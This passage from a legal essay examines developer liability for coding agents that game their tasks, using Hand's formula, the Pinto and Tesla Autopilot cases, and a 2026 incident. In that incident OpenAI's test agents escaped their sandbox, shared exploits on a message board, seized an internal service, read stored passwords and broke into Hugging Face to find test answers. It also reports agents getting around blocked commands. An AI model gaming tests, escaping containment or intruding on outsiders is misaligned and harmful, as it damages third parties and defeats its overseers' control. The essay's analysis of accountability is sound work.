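At $5 million per serious harm, hardening would cut the expected harm per session from $10 to $1.23, a reduction of $8.77. Thaman doesn't give a cost for the work, but if it costs $1 million in all, or $1 per session, leaving it out is plainly careless by Hand's formula.

| | Without hardening | With hardening |
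|---|---|---|
| Expected serious harms in a million sessions | 2 | 0.25 |
| Chance of at least one | 86% | 22% |
| Expected harm per session | $10 | $1.23 |
| Cost of hardening per session | $0 | $1 |
| Benefit left after both costs | $40 | $47.77 |

A release can be worthwhile overall and still involve an unjustified risk, because a benefit justifies only the risk needed to get it. In the first column, the benefit is five times the expected harm even without hardening. But the developer could have avoided most of that harm and still provided nearly all of the benefit.

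The same reasoning justifies the risk that remains after a developer has taken reasonable care. Having someone review every session might remove most of the remaining $1.23 of expected harm, but if it cost $15 per session, Hand's formula would not require it. Even Walzer's stricter test would probably not require a precaution that cost at least twelve times the harm it prevented. The agent would still game some sessions and have a 22 percent chance of seriously harming someone, which is a substantial risk but a justified one on these figures.

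### Why the reduction may not carry over

The calculation relies on the assumption that harm falls in proportion to gaming, which may be false. Hardening may mostly stop harmless exploits, such as copying an answer from a neighbouring folder, and leave the dangerous ones. Agents may also respond to a closed loophole by trying something worse. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain GitHub commands, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

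If the remaining gamed sessions were about eight times as dangerous on average, with 1 in 1,230 doing serious harm instead of 1 in 10,000, the benefit would disappear. A developer can't measure such rare harms directly, but it can check whether its agent probes the network more often after a fix.

A developer also has less control than Thaman, who could redesign the whole environment. Its customers run its agent on their own systems, with their own tests and passwords. The developer can still harden its training tasks, set cautious default permissions and warn customers about tests that are easy to game, but it can't count on the full 87.7 percent.

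Precautions could also reduce harm by more than they reduce gaming. For example, cutting off network access might prevent nearly all intrusions while leaving the exploit rate unchanged. A developer defending its release therefore needs evidence about the precautions it actually used. An impressive percentage from someone else's benchmark isn't enough, and for the same reason it doesn't prove that a developer without those precautions caused a particular harm.

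### No complete remedy

Developers can truthfully say that nobody knows how to eliminate gaming. Rogero agrees that the field has not found a solution that will hold up as models rapidly become more capable. This is a good answer to someone who demands a perfect agent, but it doesn't excuse a developer that could have removed most of the risk with a partial remedy and didn't.

The lack of a remedy can even be a reason not to release an agent. Thaman's agents gamed more when the tasks were harder, so a low exploit rate on routine work doesn't justify giving an agent difficult work where a failure could kill someone. If no precaution makes that risk acceptable, the developer should keep the agent out of such work.

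Gaming can persist after reasonable care, and a victim may struggle to prove carelessness without a way to find out which precautions the developer skipped. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts borrow a malfunction doctrine from product liability law. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The doctrine would apply, for example, to an agent that broke into a company's server. A careful developer could still win, but it would have good reason to show the jury its precautions.

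Ramakrishnan would also have courts extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries where a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. This could help a customer who lost money because an agent faked its results, but not one whose agent merely did disappointing work.

### Rivals do the same

A developer may also argue that it followed common industry practice. Courts treat such practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't let an industry set its own standard. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a gale. The tugs had no working radios and missed weather reports that would have led them to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand, who also wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, held that this did not excuse the lack of them, because a whole trade may be too slow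 to adopt a cheap and useful device.

Thaman's hardening measures are much like those radios. Public benchmarks rarely use them, which suggests that the people who run benchmarks have been slow, not that the measures are impractical. Benchmark practice doesn't show what developers do in private, however, and there may not be a uniform practice to appeal to. On the same 20 tasks, Ozer and Nti found no cheating by two Claude models and cheating in every attempt by Gemini 3.6 Flash. Such differences make it harder to argue that nobody could have done better, though they don't show which precautions each company took.

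Competition makes the reply more sympathetic. A developer that closes its loopholes may score lower on benchmarks than rivals that don't, and lose customers as a result. But the lost points came from gaming, which gave customers nothing useful. Losing them hurts the developer but not society, so the loss should count for little in B. If a precaution makes the agent worse at honest work, the developer is entitled to count that loss.

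### Large benefits

The time coding agents save people supports releasing a reasonably safe agent, and a developer can fairly say that a rule keeping them off the market would do more harm than good. But it doesn't support leaving out a precaution that would preserve nearly all of the benefit. If each session in the example were worth $5,000 instead of $50, hardening would still cost $1 and prevent $8.77 of harm.

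Large benefits matter more when a precaution would delay the release. If the million sessions are spread over a year, a week's delay would mean about 19,000 fewer sessions, worth roughly $770,000 at a net benefit of $40 each. Hardening would prevent about $8.8 million of harm over the year, so a week's delay would be worth it. A six-month delay would cost about $20 million and would not be worth it, unless the developer could release the agent with limited permissions in the meantime. These estimates assume that customers would not use something else while they waited, so they probably overstate the cost of delay.

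### Ordinary carelessness and gross departure

A developer that fails Hand's formula is negligent in a civil case and usually has to pay for the damage. Criminal recklessness also requires that the developer was aware of the risk and that its conduct was a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct. The gap between the cost of precautions and the expected harm is a useful guide to whether a deviation is gross, although no court measures grossness as a ratio of the two.

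If hardening had cost $8 per session, the developer would have saved $8 by omitting a precaution that would have prevented $8.77 of harm. Sensible engineers could disagree about figures that close, and a jury that found the omission careless would have little reason to call it criminal. At $1 per session, the omission is hard to defend on any estimate. But it still looks like ordinary carelessness if a busy team underestimated the work's importance, especially if most competitors made the same mistake, since common practice carries more weight in a criminal case than in a civil one.

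It would be different if the engineers had built and tested the fix, told the managers that it should cut the chance of serious harm from 86 to 22 percent, and been overruled because it would lower a benchmark score. The managers would then have knowingly exposed strangers to the extra risk, with a fix available, to protect a score that was partly the product of gaming. A jury could reasonably call that a gross departure even if every rival had done the same.

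## What a company knew, how it is proved and what measuring does to blame

The managers who overruled the fix knew about the risk because their engineers had told them. But in most large companies the relevant facts are scattered across several teams. A company has no mind, so courts need a rule about whose knowledge counts.

### Adding up what employees know

American federal courts have long treated an employee's knowledge as the company's. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces this to a 1909 Supreme Court decision, which held that corporations may be charged with the knowledge and purposes of agents acting within their authority. A company could escape liability under this rule if its managers divided up the work so that no single employee knew enough to be guilty.

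In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to file required reports of cash withdrawals over $10,000. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than that by handing one teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a second employee knew another part, the bank knew both.

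This is the collective-knowledge doctrine, and prosecutors can't count on it. According to Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), it appears only sporadically in the case law. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to use it in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, a civil case about false claims for government money, partly because it could make a company liable for knowing something that none of its employees knew. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* warns that defining corporate knowledge too broadly would discourage useful activities and lead companies to overspend on compliance.

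Pooling several teams' records might yield the 86 percent figure, but if nobody at the company had worked it out, the records would be evidence of negligence rather than recklessness. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would do much better to find one person who had put the facts together.

The person who knew may also have to be senior. For most of the offenses it defines, the Model Penal Code holds a corporation responsible only if the board or a "high managerial agent" authorized, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime. In a state that follows this rule, an engineer's awareness would not be enough unless the engineer's warning reached someone with the power to act on it.

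### The English rule

English courts used to apply an even stricter test, the identification rule, under which a company had a guilty state of mind only if a person senior enough to be its "directing mind and will" had one. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against its operator failed because the prosecution couldn't show that any one senior person was guilty, and the judge would not combine several people's failings.

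Parliament has since widened the rule. A 2023 act made companies liable for economic crimes, such as fraud, that their senior managers committed. As CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains, section 250 of that act extended this to every criminal offence. The section came into force on 29 June 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Business crime*, a company now commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority.

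Whether someone is a senior manager depends on what they do, not their job title. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the term probably covers anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how a substantial part of the organisation's activities are run, or who actually manages them. The head of a developer's agent business would very likely qualify, but an engineer who only runs the tests would not. SMB's *Taxi for "directing mind and will"! A suitable vehicle has arrived* (2026) cautions that the test is less straightforward than its supporters suggest and that prosecutions will depend heavily on the public interest.

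The act greatly increases the number of people whose guilt can make the company guilty, but it doesn't combine what they know. One senior manager might know that the agent games its tasks, and another that it has open network access, without either being aware of a serious risk to outsiders. In that case, the company hasn't been reckless.

### What Ford's records showed

The best-known case about what a manufacturer knew concerns the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford designed in a hurry in the late 1960s. The company wanted it to weigh at most 2,000 pounds and cost at most $2,000. The styling put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a collision.

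In May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway. A car that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit it from behind, and the Pinto caught fire. Gray died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned but survived.

Judge Tamura's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) describes the evidence in the lawsuit that followed. When Ford crash-tested prototypes and finished Pintos at 21 miles per hour, their fuel tanks tore or punctured. Versions with a stronger rear structure or a rubber lining in the tank passed similar tests. For $15.30 per car, Ford could have reinforced the rear, smoothed the axle housing that punctured the tank, improved the bumper and added crush space. Those changes would have made the tank safe when hit at 34 to 38 miles per hour by a car like the one that hit Gray.

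The test results had gone up the chain of command to the people who approved production, so the court did not need to pool different employees' knowledge. One vice-president had admitted knowing about the results. Another had chaired a meeting in April 1971 where attendees discussed how much Ford would save by putting off even minimal fixes. Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that top management went ahead knowing both the danger and how little it would cost to remove it.

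Ford objected that two of the engineers who knew about the defect had no power to change the design. The court replied that, if so, people who had that power must have made the decision. It added that a company should not escape liability by handing crucial policy decisions to someone with a nonmanagerial title.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. The appeals court upheld that amount, finding substantial evidence that Ford had consciously disregarded the probability of injury. Ford had objected that the jury instructions mentioned only "possible" results, and argued that this standard could condemn almost any design because a safer one is nearly always possible. The court agreed that probability was the right test, but thought the jury could not have been misled because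 Grimshaw's lawyers had argued that injuries were virtually certain.

### The cost memo

Most people who have heard of the Pinto know of a different document. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of delaying cheap improvements for eight years because a cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life had found them unprofitable. The magazine printed the figures from *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). A change costing $11 per vehicle would prevent 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burn injuries, at $67,000 each, and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, at $700 each. The total benefit was $49.5 million and the total cost was $137 million.

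The memo's heading and figures show that it analysed fuel leaks in a rollover test, across 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks. It was not a study of the Pinto's fuel tank, and Gray's car was hit from behind. The law professor Gary Schwartz re-examined the case in a 1991 article. According to WardsAuto's summary of it, Ford wrote the memo for regulators, and it dealt with American vehicles in general. The memo is therefore weak evidence of why Ford built the Pinto as it did. The crash tests and the 1971 report are much stronger evidence, and Schwartz's correction does not affect them.

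The memo's arithmetic is also less damning than its reputation suggests. The change would have cost $11 per vehicle and prevented about $4 of harm, so by Hand's formula, leaving it out was not careless if the memo's values were right. But the result depends on the value placed on a life; with the other figures unchanged, the change breaks even at about $690,000 per death and is clearly worthwhile at the millions that regulators use today. Critics have a good argument that the memo's $200,000 was far too low, but it is much harder to argue that Ford should not have done the calculation.

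### The Indiana acquittal

In August 1978, a van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind on an Indiana highway, and the fire killed three young women. A local prosecutor charged Ford with reckless homicide, which carried a maximum fine of $30,000. In 1980 the jury acquitted the company.

The two juries had to decide similar questions about Ford's state of mind, since conscious disregard of a probable injury is close to recklessness, but they heard different evidence. The Indiana judge excluded Ford's test results for Pintos built before 1973 because the design had changed. Those results had been central to Grimshaw's case.

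The cause of the deaths was also less clear. In *Is Pinto a Criminal?*, the legal scholar Richard Epstein recounts that the prosecution put the difference in speed between the van and the car at only 15 miles per hour. Then a hospital orderly testified that one of the women told him before she died that they had stopped on the road to retrieve a fuel cap. If the car was stationary, the van would have hit it much harder than the prosecution claimed, perhaps too hard for any of the proposed fixes to have helped.

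The prosecution also had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In California, Ford had asked for a lower standard, "clear and convincing evidence", but the court applied a still lower one. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can say which of these differences mattered most.

Epstein thinks the prosecution of Ford should never have happened. Civil courts expect a manufacturer to balance the cost of a precaution against the injuries it would prevent. A company that does this knows that some accidents will still occur, and Epstein thinks it would be perverse to let the company make the calculation under civil law and then convict it of a crime for doing so. Epstein concludes that a conviction should require bad faith, meaning that Ford's own officials believed the car was unreasonably dangerous. An honest mistake in the calculation would not be enough.

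The argument about calculation is persuasive, but the requirement of bad faith goes too far. Under the Code, the jury judges whether a known risk was justified. A manager may know that a cheap part would prevent fatal fires but sincerely think that saving the money matters more. Epstein's test would acquit that manager because of those bad values, even though the manager is aware of everything that makes the decision wrong.

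### Known misuse of Tesla's Autopilot

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a more recent case, concerns an automated system whose users did not behave as its maker wanted. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot can steer and control speed but needs an attentive driver. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing a 22-year-old woman and severely injuring her boyfriend.

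Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* sets out the plaintiffs' two main criticisms of the design. The first was that drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, including on the road where the crash happened. The second was that for years Tesla had checked drivers' attention by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel, which is only a proxy for attention.

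In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages. Florida law allows these against a car manufacturer only on clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. After a fatal crash in 2016, federal crash investigators had recommended that Tesla limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and there was evidence that Tesla had the technology to do this. The court held that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and increase its profits.

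A few months earlier, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. It found no evidence that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its driving features were likely to kill or seriously injure people, and some evidence that they were state of the art. The federal judge in *Benavides* distinguished *Banner* mainly because the *Benavides* plaintiffs could point to a written warning, to other manufacturers that had avoided the danger, and to Tesla's ability to do the same.

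In August 2025, the jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, so the award may not survive. A conservative legal group argues in a supporting brief, summarised in WLF's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026), that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November the company was still urging the appeals court to set the verdict aside, blaming the driver's recklessness.

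Even so, the case is a warning to developers whose customers give agents more access than the agents were designed to handle. Tesla did not want drivers to misuse Autopilot, but it could not claim ignorance, because crash investigators had told it that they would. An outside evaluator can put a developer on notice in the same way by publishing an agent's exploit rate or sending it to the developer.

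### The incentive not to measure

Ford's crash tests helped Grimshaw win, and a jury that did not see them acquitted Ford in another trial. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs' expert relied partly on Tesla's own survey, in which nearly 7 percent of respondents thought the name Autopilot meant the car could drive itself. A cynical lawyer might advise a developer not to run tests or surveys.

The advice would have some basis in law, because a company that is unaware of a risk is at most negligent, and negligence is seldom a crime. Ignorance is less useful in an ordinary civil suit, where skipping a test can itself be negligent. But it may protect the company from punitive damages, which can be much larger than the compensation.

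The running example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the developer has to compensate every victim. If it never measures gaming, it expects two serious harms and $10 million in compensation. If it does measure, it learns that hardening is worthwhile, spends $1 million on it and expects to pay $1.23 million in compensation. Measuring saves it $7.77 million, not counting the cost of the tests.

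Now suppose juries treat any measured exploit rate as proof of conscious disregard and add $40 million in punitive damages for each harm that still happens. With about 0.246 harms expected after hardening, this adds $9.84 million to the developer's expected costs. The developer would save money by not measuring, even though measuring prevents seven-eighths of the harm. This is the case whenever punitive damages exceed about $32 million per harm.

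Simons argues that a careful cost-benefit study should not by itself incriminate the company that did it. This fits his view that being sure an activity will hurt somebody does not make the activity worse. If Agatha, the careful tunnel builder, hired a statistician to predict the dozen injuries her project would cause, she would be no more to blame than if she took the same precautions without one.

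A study can still reveal wrongdoing. It might show that the company counted only the compensation it expected to pay, ignoring victims who were unlikely to sue, or that it rejected a cheap and effective precaution. The *Grimshaw* court did not carefully separate these faults from the act of calculating. It criticised Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits", which could describe many safety decisions, but it also relied on evidence that the fixes were cheap and that Ford had put them off. Punishment should depend on that kind of evidence. If juries punished only developers that measured a risk and then left out a cheap precaution, the developer in the example would have no reason to avoid testing.

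Lawmakers could go further and keep test results out of court. This would remove the incentive not to test, but it would protect a company that ignored its tests as fully as one that acted on them, and that harm outweighs the benefit. American evidence law already treats repairs this way, so a plaintiff generally can't use a fix made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless before it. (Tesla argued that its 2023 Autopilot recall was inadmissible, and the judge found enough evidence for punitive damages without it.) A similar rule for tests would have kept Ford's crash results from the jury in Grimshaw.

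### Willful blindness

Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. A courier who strongly suspects that a suitcase contains drugs therefore can't avoid a finding of knowledge by choosing not to open it.

The Supreme Court set out the federal test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. A Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer, using one bought outside the United States that had no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that the design was a copy. The Court held that to be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court said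 this standard requires more than recklessness.

A developer that never thought of testing for gaming would meet neither requirement. A developer might meet both if it suspected a serious problem and cancelled the test that would have confirmed it, or if its managers told the safety team to stop putting results in writing.

The Code's willful blindness rule covers only existing facts. According to its official commentary, the rule does not extend to the results of a person's conduct, which are still in the future when the person acts. Whether an agent's test environment is connected to the internet and whether the agent has already broken into someone's computer are existing facts, so a manager who strongly suspects either and refuses to check can be treated as knowing it. Whether the agent will hurt somebody next month is a future result. For that, the Code still requires awareness that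 the harm is practically certain, so an 86 percent chance of harm does not amount to knowledge, even if the manager was willfully blind.

The limit matters less for recklessness. Someone who avoids a test because they fear what it will show is already aware of a risk, and a prosecutor can use the avoidance as evidence of that awareness. Refusing to measure mainly protects people who never suspected a risk. As more developers and outside researchers publish exploit rates, fewer people in charge of releasing an agent will be able to credibly claim they suspected nothing.

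### Laws that require developers to look

Legislatures can also require companies to find out what risks their models pose. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

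A developer that has filed such an assessment can hardly claim later that nobody at the company considered the risk. The duty also makes ignorance less of a competitive advantage, because the developer's large rivals must produce the same kind of record.

However, SB 53 covers only a small part of the harm that gaming might do. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A serious harm in the running example costs $5 million, so it would take 200 of them at once to reach $1 billion. The damage from an agent deleting a customer's database falls far below the threshold. The developer must assess whether its model might evade human control on a catastrophic scale, but does not have to measure how often the model games ordinary tasks.

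SB 53 also lets developers design their own assessments, so a company can comply without investigating thoroughly. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing and to report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to property. Neither law requires a developer to publish an exploit rate. A requirement to measure gaming on realistic tasks, using a published method, would do much more to prevent companies from remaining ignorant of the problem.

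### Writing the risk down

Defense lawyers don't generally advise their clients to stay ignorant. After the agent intrusions of July 2026, a law firm recommended in a note on Mondaq (2026) that companies document every decision about an agent's safeguards before making it. If a test requires weaker safeguards, the company should record its risk assessment, the containment measures it is relying on and who approved the decision. The firm says a documented risk analysis can be an effective defense to a claim of recklessness.

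This defense relies on a record that proves the company was aware of the risk, so the company can no longer deny awareness. The same record is evidence that the risk was justified, or at least that taking it was not a gross deviation. A careful developer is usually better off with this defense, because a denial of awareness is increasingly hard to believe and may fail anyway once employees testify, as Copp did against Ford.

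A written risk analysis hurts a developer that doesn't act on it. A memo estimating that a $1 million fix would prevent $8.77 million of harm is excellent evidence for the defense if the company made the fix and for the prosecution if it didn't. Having lawyers supervise the study may keep some of it confidential, but a company that relies on the analysis in court will normally have to disclose it, including the parts that hurt its case.

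The record should also date from before the release, when the company could still have chosen differently, if it is to show what the company weighed. An analysis written after an accident mostly reflects what the company's lawyers thought would help. A developer that wants to use this defense therefore has to measure its agent's specification gaming early enough that the result could still delay the launch.

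## The agent intrusions of 2026 as a test of the defense

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers to get a better result on the test. This is the best-documented case so far of specification gaming that harmed an outsider, and OpenAI's account of it is close to a pure side-effect defense.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol and to a research model it never meant to release. The agents ran in a sandbox, an environment OpenAI had built to keep them off the public internet. The company had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers, to see what the models could do without them. On July 8 the agents reached the internet and began looking for solutions to their tasks. They guessed that Hugging Face might have some, and broke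 into it between July 11 and July 13.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that apparently concerned the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that the intruders were probably its own agents.

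METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, investigated why the agents broke in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that some agents had read a published description of the test, which said that a right answer counted only if the model had exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI's own scorer didn't check this, so the break-in didn't raise the agents' scores.

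The intrusions did nothing for OpenAI either. The company wanted to measure hacking ability, and a copied answer spoils the measurement. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own network and read its stored passwords, which is hard to explain as part of any company plan. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the tasks, and it is almost certainly right that those actions were neither its aim nor its means.

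The intrusion also differed from the running example because the runs were not independent. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared an improvised message board, so when one agent found a security flaw, the others could soon use it. A developer that estimated its risk by multiplying the rate per run by the number of runs would have missed this dependence.

### The other disclosures

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review the transcripts of its own security tests. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no access. Meta later reported that a misconfigured test had let one of its models hack another company, and Google made a similar disclosure in September,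 according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

A developer that misconfigures its sandbox but sincerely believes it is sealed is at most negligent. OpenAI's fault is of a different kind, because it had evidence before July 8 that its sandbox leaked.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI had known about specification gaming for a decade, and its post on the intrusion reprints the picture of the boat going round in circles. According to the state of California, OpenAI had also been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly as long. A more specific warning came on May 11, 2026, in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI that introduced the ExploitGym test. The blogger seldo points out in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the test's hidden answers, but that 90 of them didn't count because the model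 had used a flaw other than the assigned one.

Those warnings made gaming foreseeable, and perhaps gaming by hacking, but they did not show that an agent would leave the test and attack a third party. The events inside OpenAI between May and July are far more relevant to whether that was foreseeable.

| Date | Event | Who at OpenAI knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | An agent in training uses a leaked Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file | OpenAI names nobody |
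| Around May 26 | Agents get internet access that they were not supposed to have | An internal team, which saw some instances |
| June 27 | Agents in an ExploitGym run scan OpenAI's network and leave each other messages | On-call staff, who advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | An investigation finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service | Incident responders, who took the service offline |
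| July 7 | Security tests resume after two days of fixes | The staff who resumed them |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet by a new route | Apparently nobody |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads to the discovery of the intrusion | The security team |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training of the research model | Management |

The service the agents had taken over was one of the few parts of the sandbox connected to the internet, because it had to download software. In July, OpenAI removed a shared password, blocked the flaws it had found and told the service's maker about one of them. But the tests then resumed with a model that OpenAI had kept training, and the agents were online again within about a day.

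OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of the July response did not know that the message board existed or understand what it meant, though another team had seen an agent using it in May. This is an unusually clear example of knowledge being scattered across a company. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

Some of the evidence OpenAI missed was harder to recognize at the time than the rest. After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, told to recreate a program without seeing it, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Nobody seems to have known how common this behavior was before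 the review, so OpenAI could have found it but did not consciously disregard it. By contrast, the staff who received the June alert traced it to the right test and decided to let the test run.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI in San Francisco. No court has ruled on its allegations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has obstructed the investigation. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is higher than any OpenAI had disclosed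 publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure counts the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

The state's wording covers several grades of fault. California accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, but this refers to OpenAI's knowledge of its own conduct, which nobody disputes much, and not to knowledge that an intrusion would follow. The state also says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would probably be reckless, while missing them would be at most negligent. California can leave the grade of fault open because neither of its claims requires proof that OpenAI wanted the intrusion or was certain it would happen.

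California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues in its nuisance claim that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This argument directly disputes that the risk was worth taking.

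OpenAI has a good answer to part of this objection. Testing dangerous abilities before release protects the public, and safeguards that block hacking would make a test of hacking useless. But that benefit justifies only the risks that the testing requires. In preliminary experiments after the intrusion, OpenAI gave its agents the instructions and tools it uses in its coding product, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than 99 percent. It also found that a reviewing model it already offered to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Instructions to be cautious might have made the models look less capable than they are, but a reviewer that only stopped attacks on outsiders seems less likely to have spoiled the test.

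The fines alone would hardly trouble OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it has named two, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and those orders could cost far more.

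OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His complaint of unfairness has some merit, since Anthropic, Meta and Google also had intrusions and California has not sued them over those. His reply may also help show that OpenAI followed common practice.

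The reply weakens OpenAI's defense, because if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI cannot easily say that nobody could have foreseen it. OpenAI could answer that the other labs identified it after July. The concession would then do no harm over the first intrusion, though it would be very damaging if there were a second. But that answer covers only intrusions, and the agents broke into Hugging Face in order to game a test. OpenAI itself describes gaming as a long-standing problem found in all current frontier language models.

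### The federal hacking statute

The obvious criminal law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of the federal criminal code. In *AI Gone Rogue*, published in August, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a company may be liable under the act when the intruder is an AI agent, because one of the offenses requires only recklessness.

| Provision | Fault required for the access or transmission | What must follow |
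|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional access | Obtaining information |
| (a)(4) | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | Obtaining something of value |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmitting code or commands | Damage, caused intentionally |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access | Damage, caused recklessly |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access | Damage and loss, with no further fault required |

Cohen and colleagues argue that a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a highly capable model on hacking tasks with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. That may be right, but in (a)(5)(B) recklessness applies only to the damage. The prosecution must first prove that the defendant intentionally accessed someone else's computer without authorization, and it is not obvious that running a test in a sandbox, even carelessly, meets that requirement.

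Nobody at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face's servers, and the company says nobody there knew about the access until a week after it ended. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, the reporter Johnson (2026) quotes Justice Department guidance that federal prosecutors must be prepared to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. The agents came closer to the required state of mind than any employee did. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". However, the law doesn't treat an agent as a person who can commit a crime, and no court has held that an agent's reasoning counts as its developer's intent.

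In a June 2026 executive order, the president told the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI agents, but a president can't remove an element from a criminal offense. Hugging Face would face the same difficulty in a civil suit under the statute, because the victim has to show a violation. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said the company isn't suing for now.

### The Morris worm

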